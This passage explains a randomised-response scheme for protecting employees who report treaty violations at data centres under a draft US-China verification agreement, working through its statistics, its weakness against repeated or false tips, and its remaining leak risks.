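Richter and Kusner assume that the verifier keeps the real number of reports secret. Article X of the draft agreement would break this assumption because it would let the United States and China read the reports about themselves. Noise in the inspection schedule would therefore not protect reporters in either country.

When people can't trust the verifier, Richter and Kusner suggest randomising each report before the verifier receives it. People could do this with Warner's cards during their routine visits to the secured building. Everyone would draw a card saying that their site's declaration is false or that it is true, in the same 70:30 ratio, and answer yes or no to whether the card is right. If all 200 employees at data centre 14 believed the declaration, about 60 would answer yes, give or take 6 or 7. If 100 of them knew it was false, about 100 would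 answer yes, and the verifier would notice. If only the engineer knew, the expected number would be 60.4, which the verifier couldn't tell from 60. The method therefore protects everyone but can only reveal a violation that many people know about.

The guarantee also applies to each report separately, so a person who files three reports can raise the employer's chance of guessing correctly by up to three times δ/2. To keep that increase within five percentage points, the verifier would have to lower δ from 0.1 to about 0.033, which raises the noise over 50 rounds from 6 reports to about 18. Counting reports also gives a malicious tip from a competitor the same weight as a detailed one from an engineer, so a rival who sent 20 false tips could largely control where the inspectors go.

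Richter and Kusner had no data from real inspections to test their method on. They also warn that the method can't protect against leaks from access logs, channels that aren't anonymous, overly narrow inspections or retaliation based on other clues. At data centre 14, the log of who opened the dashboard on 10 April probably endangers the engineer more than the date of the inspectors' arrival does.
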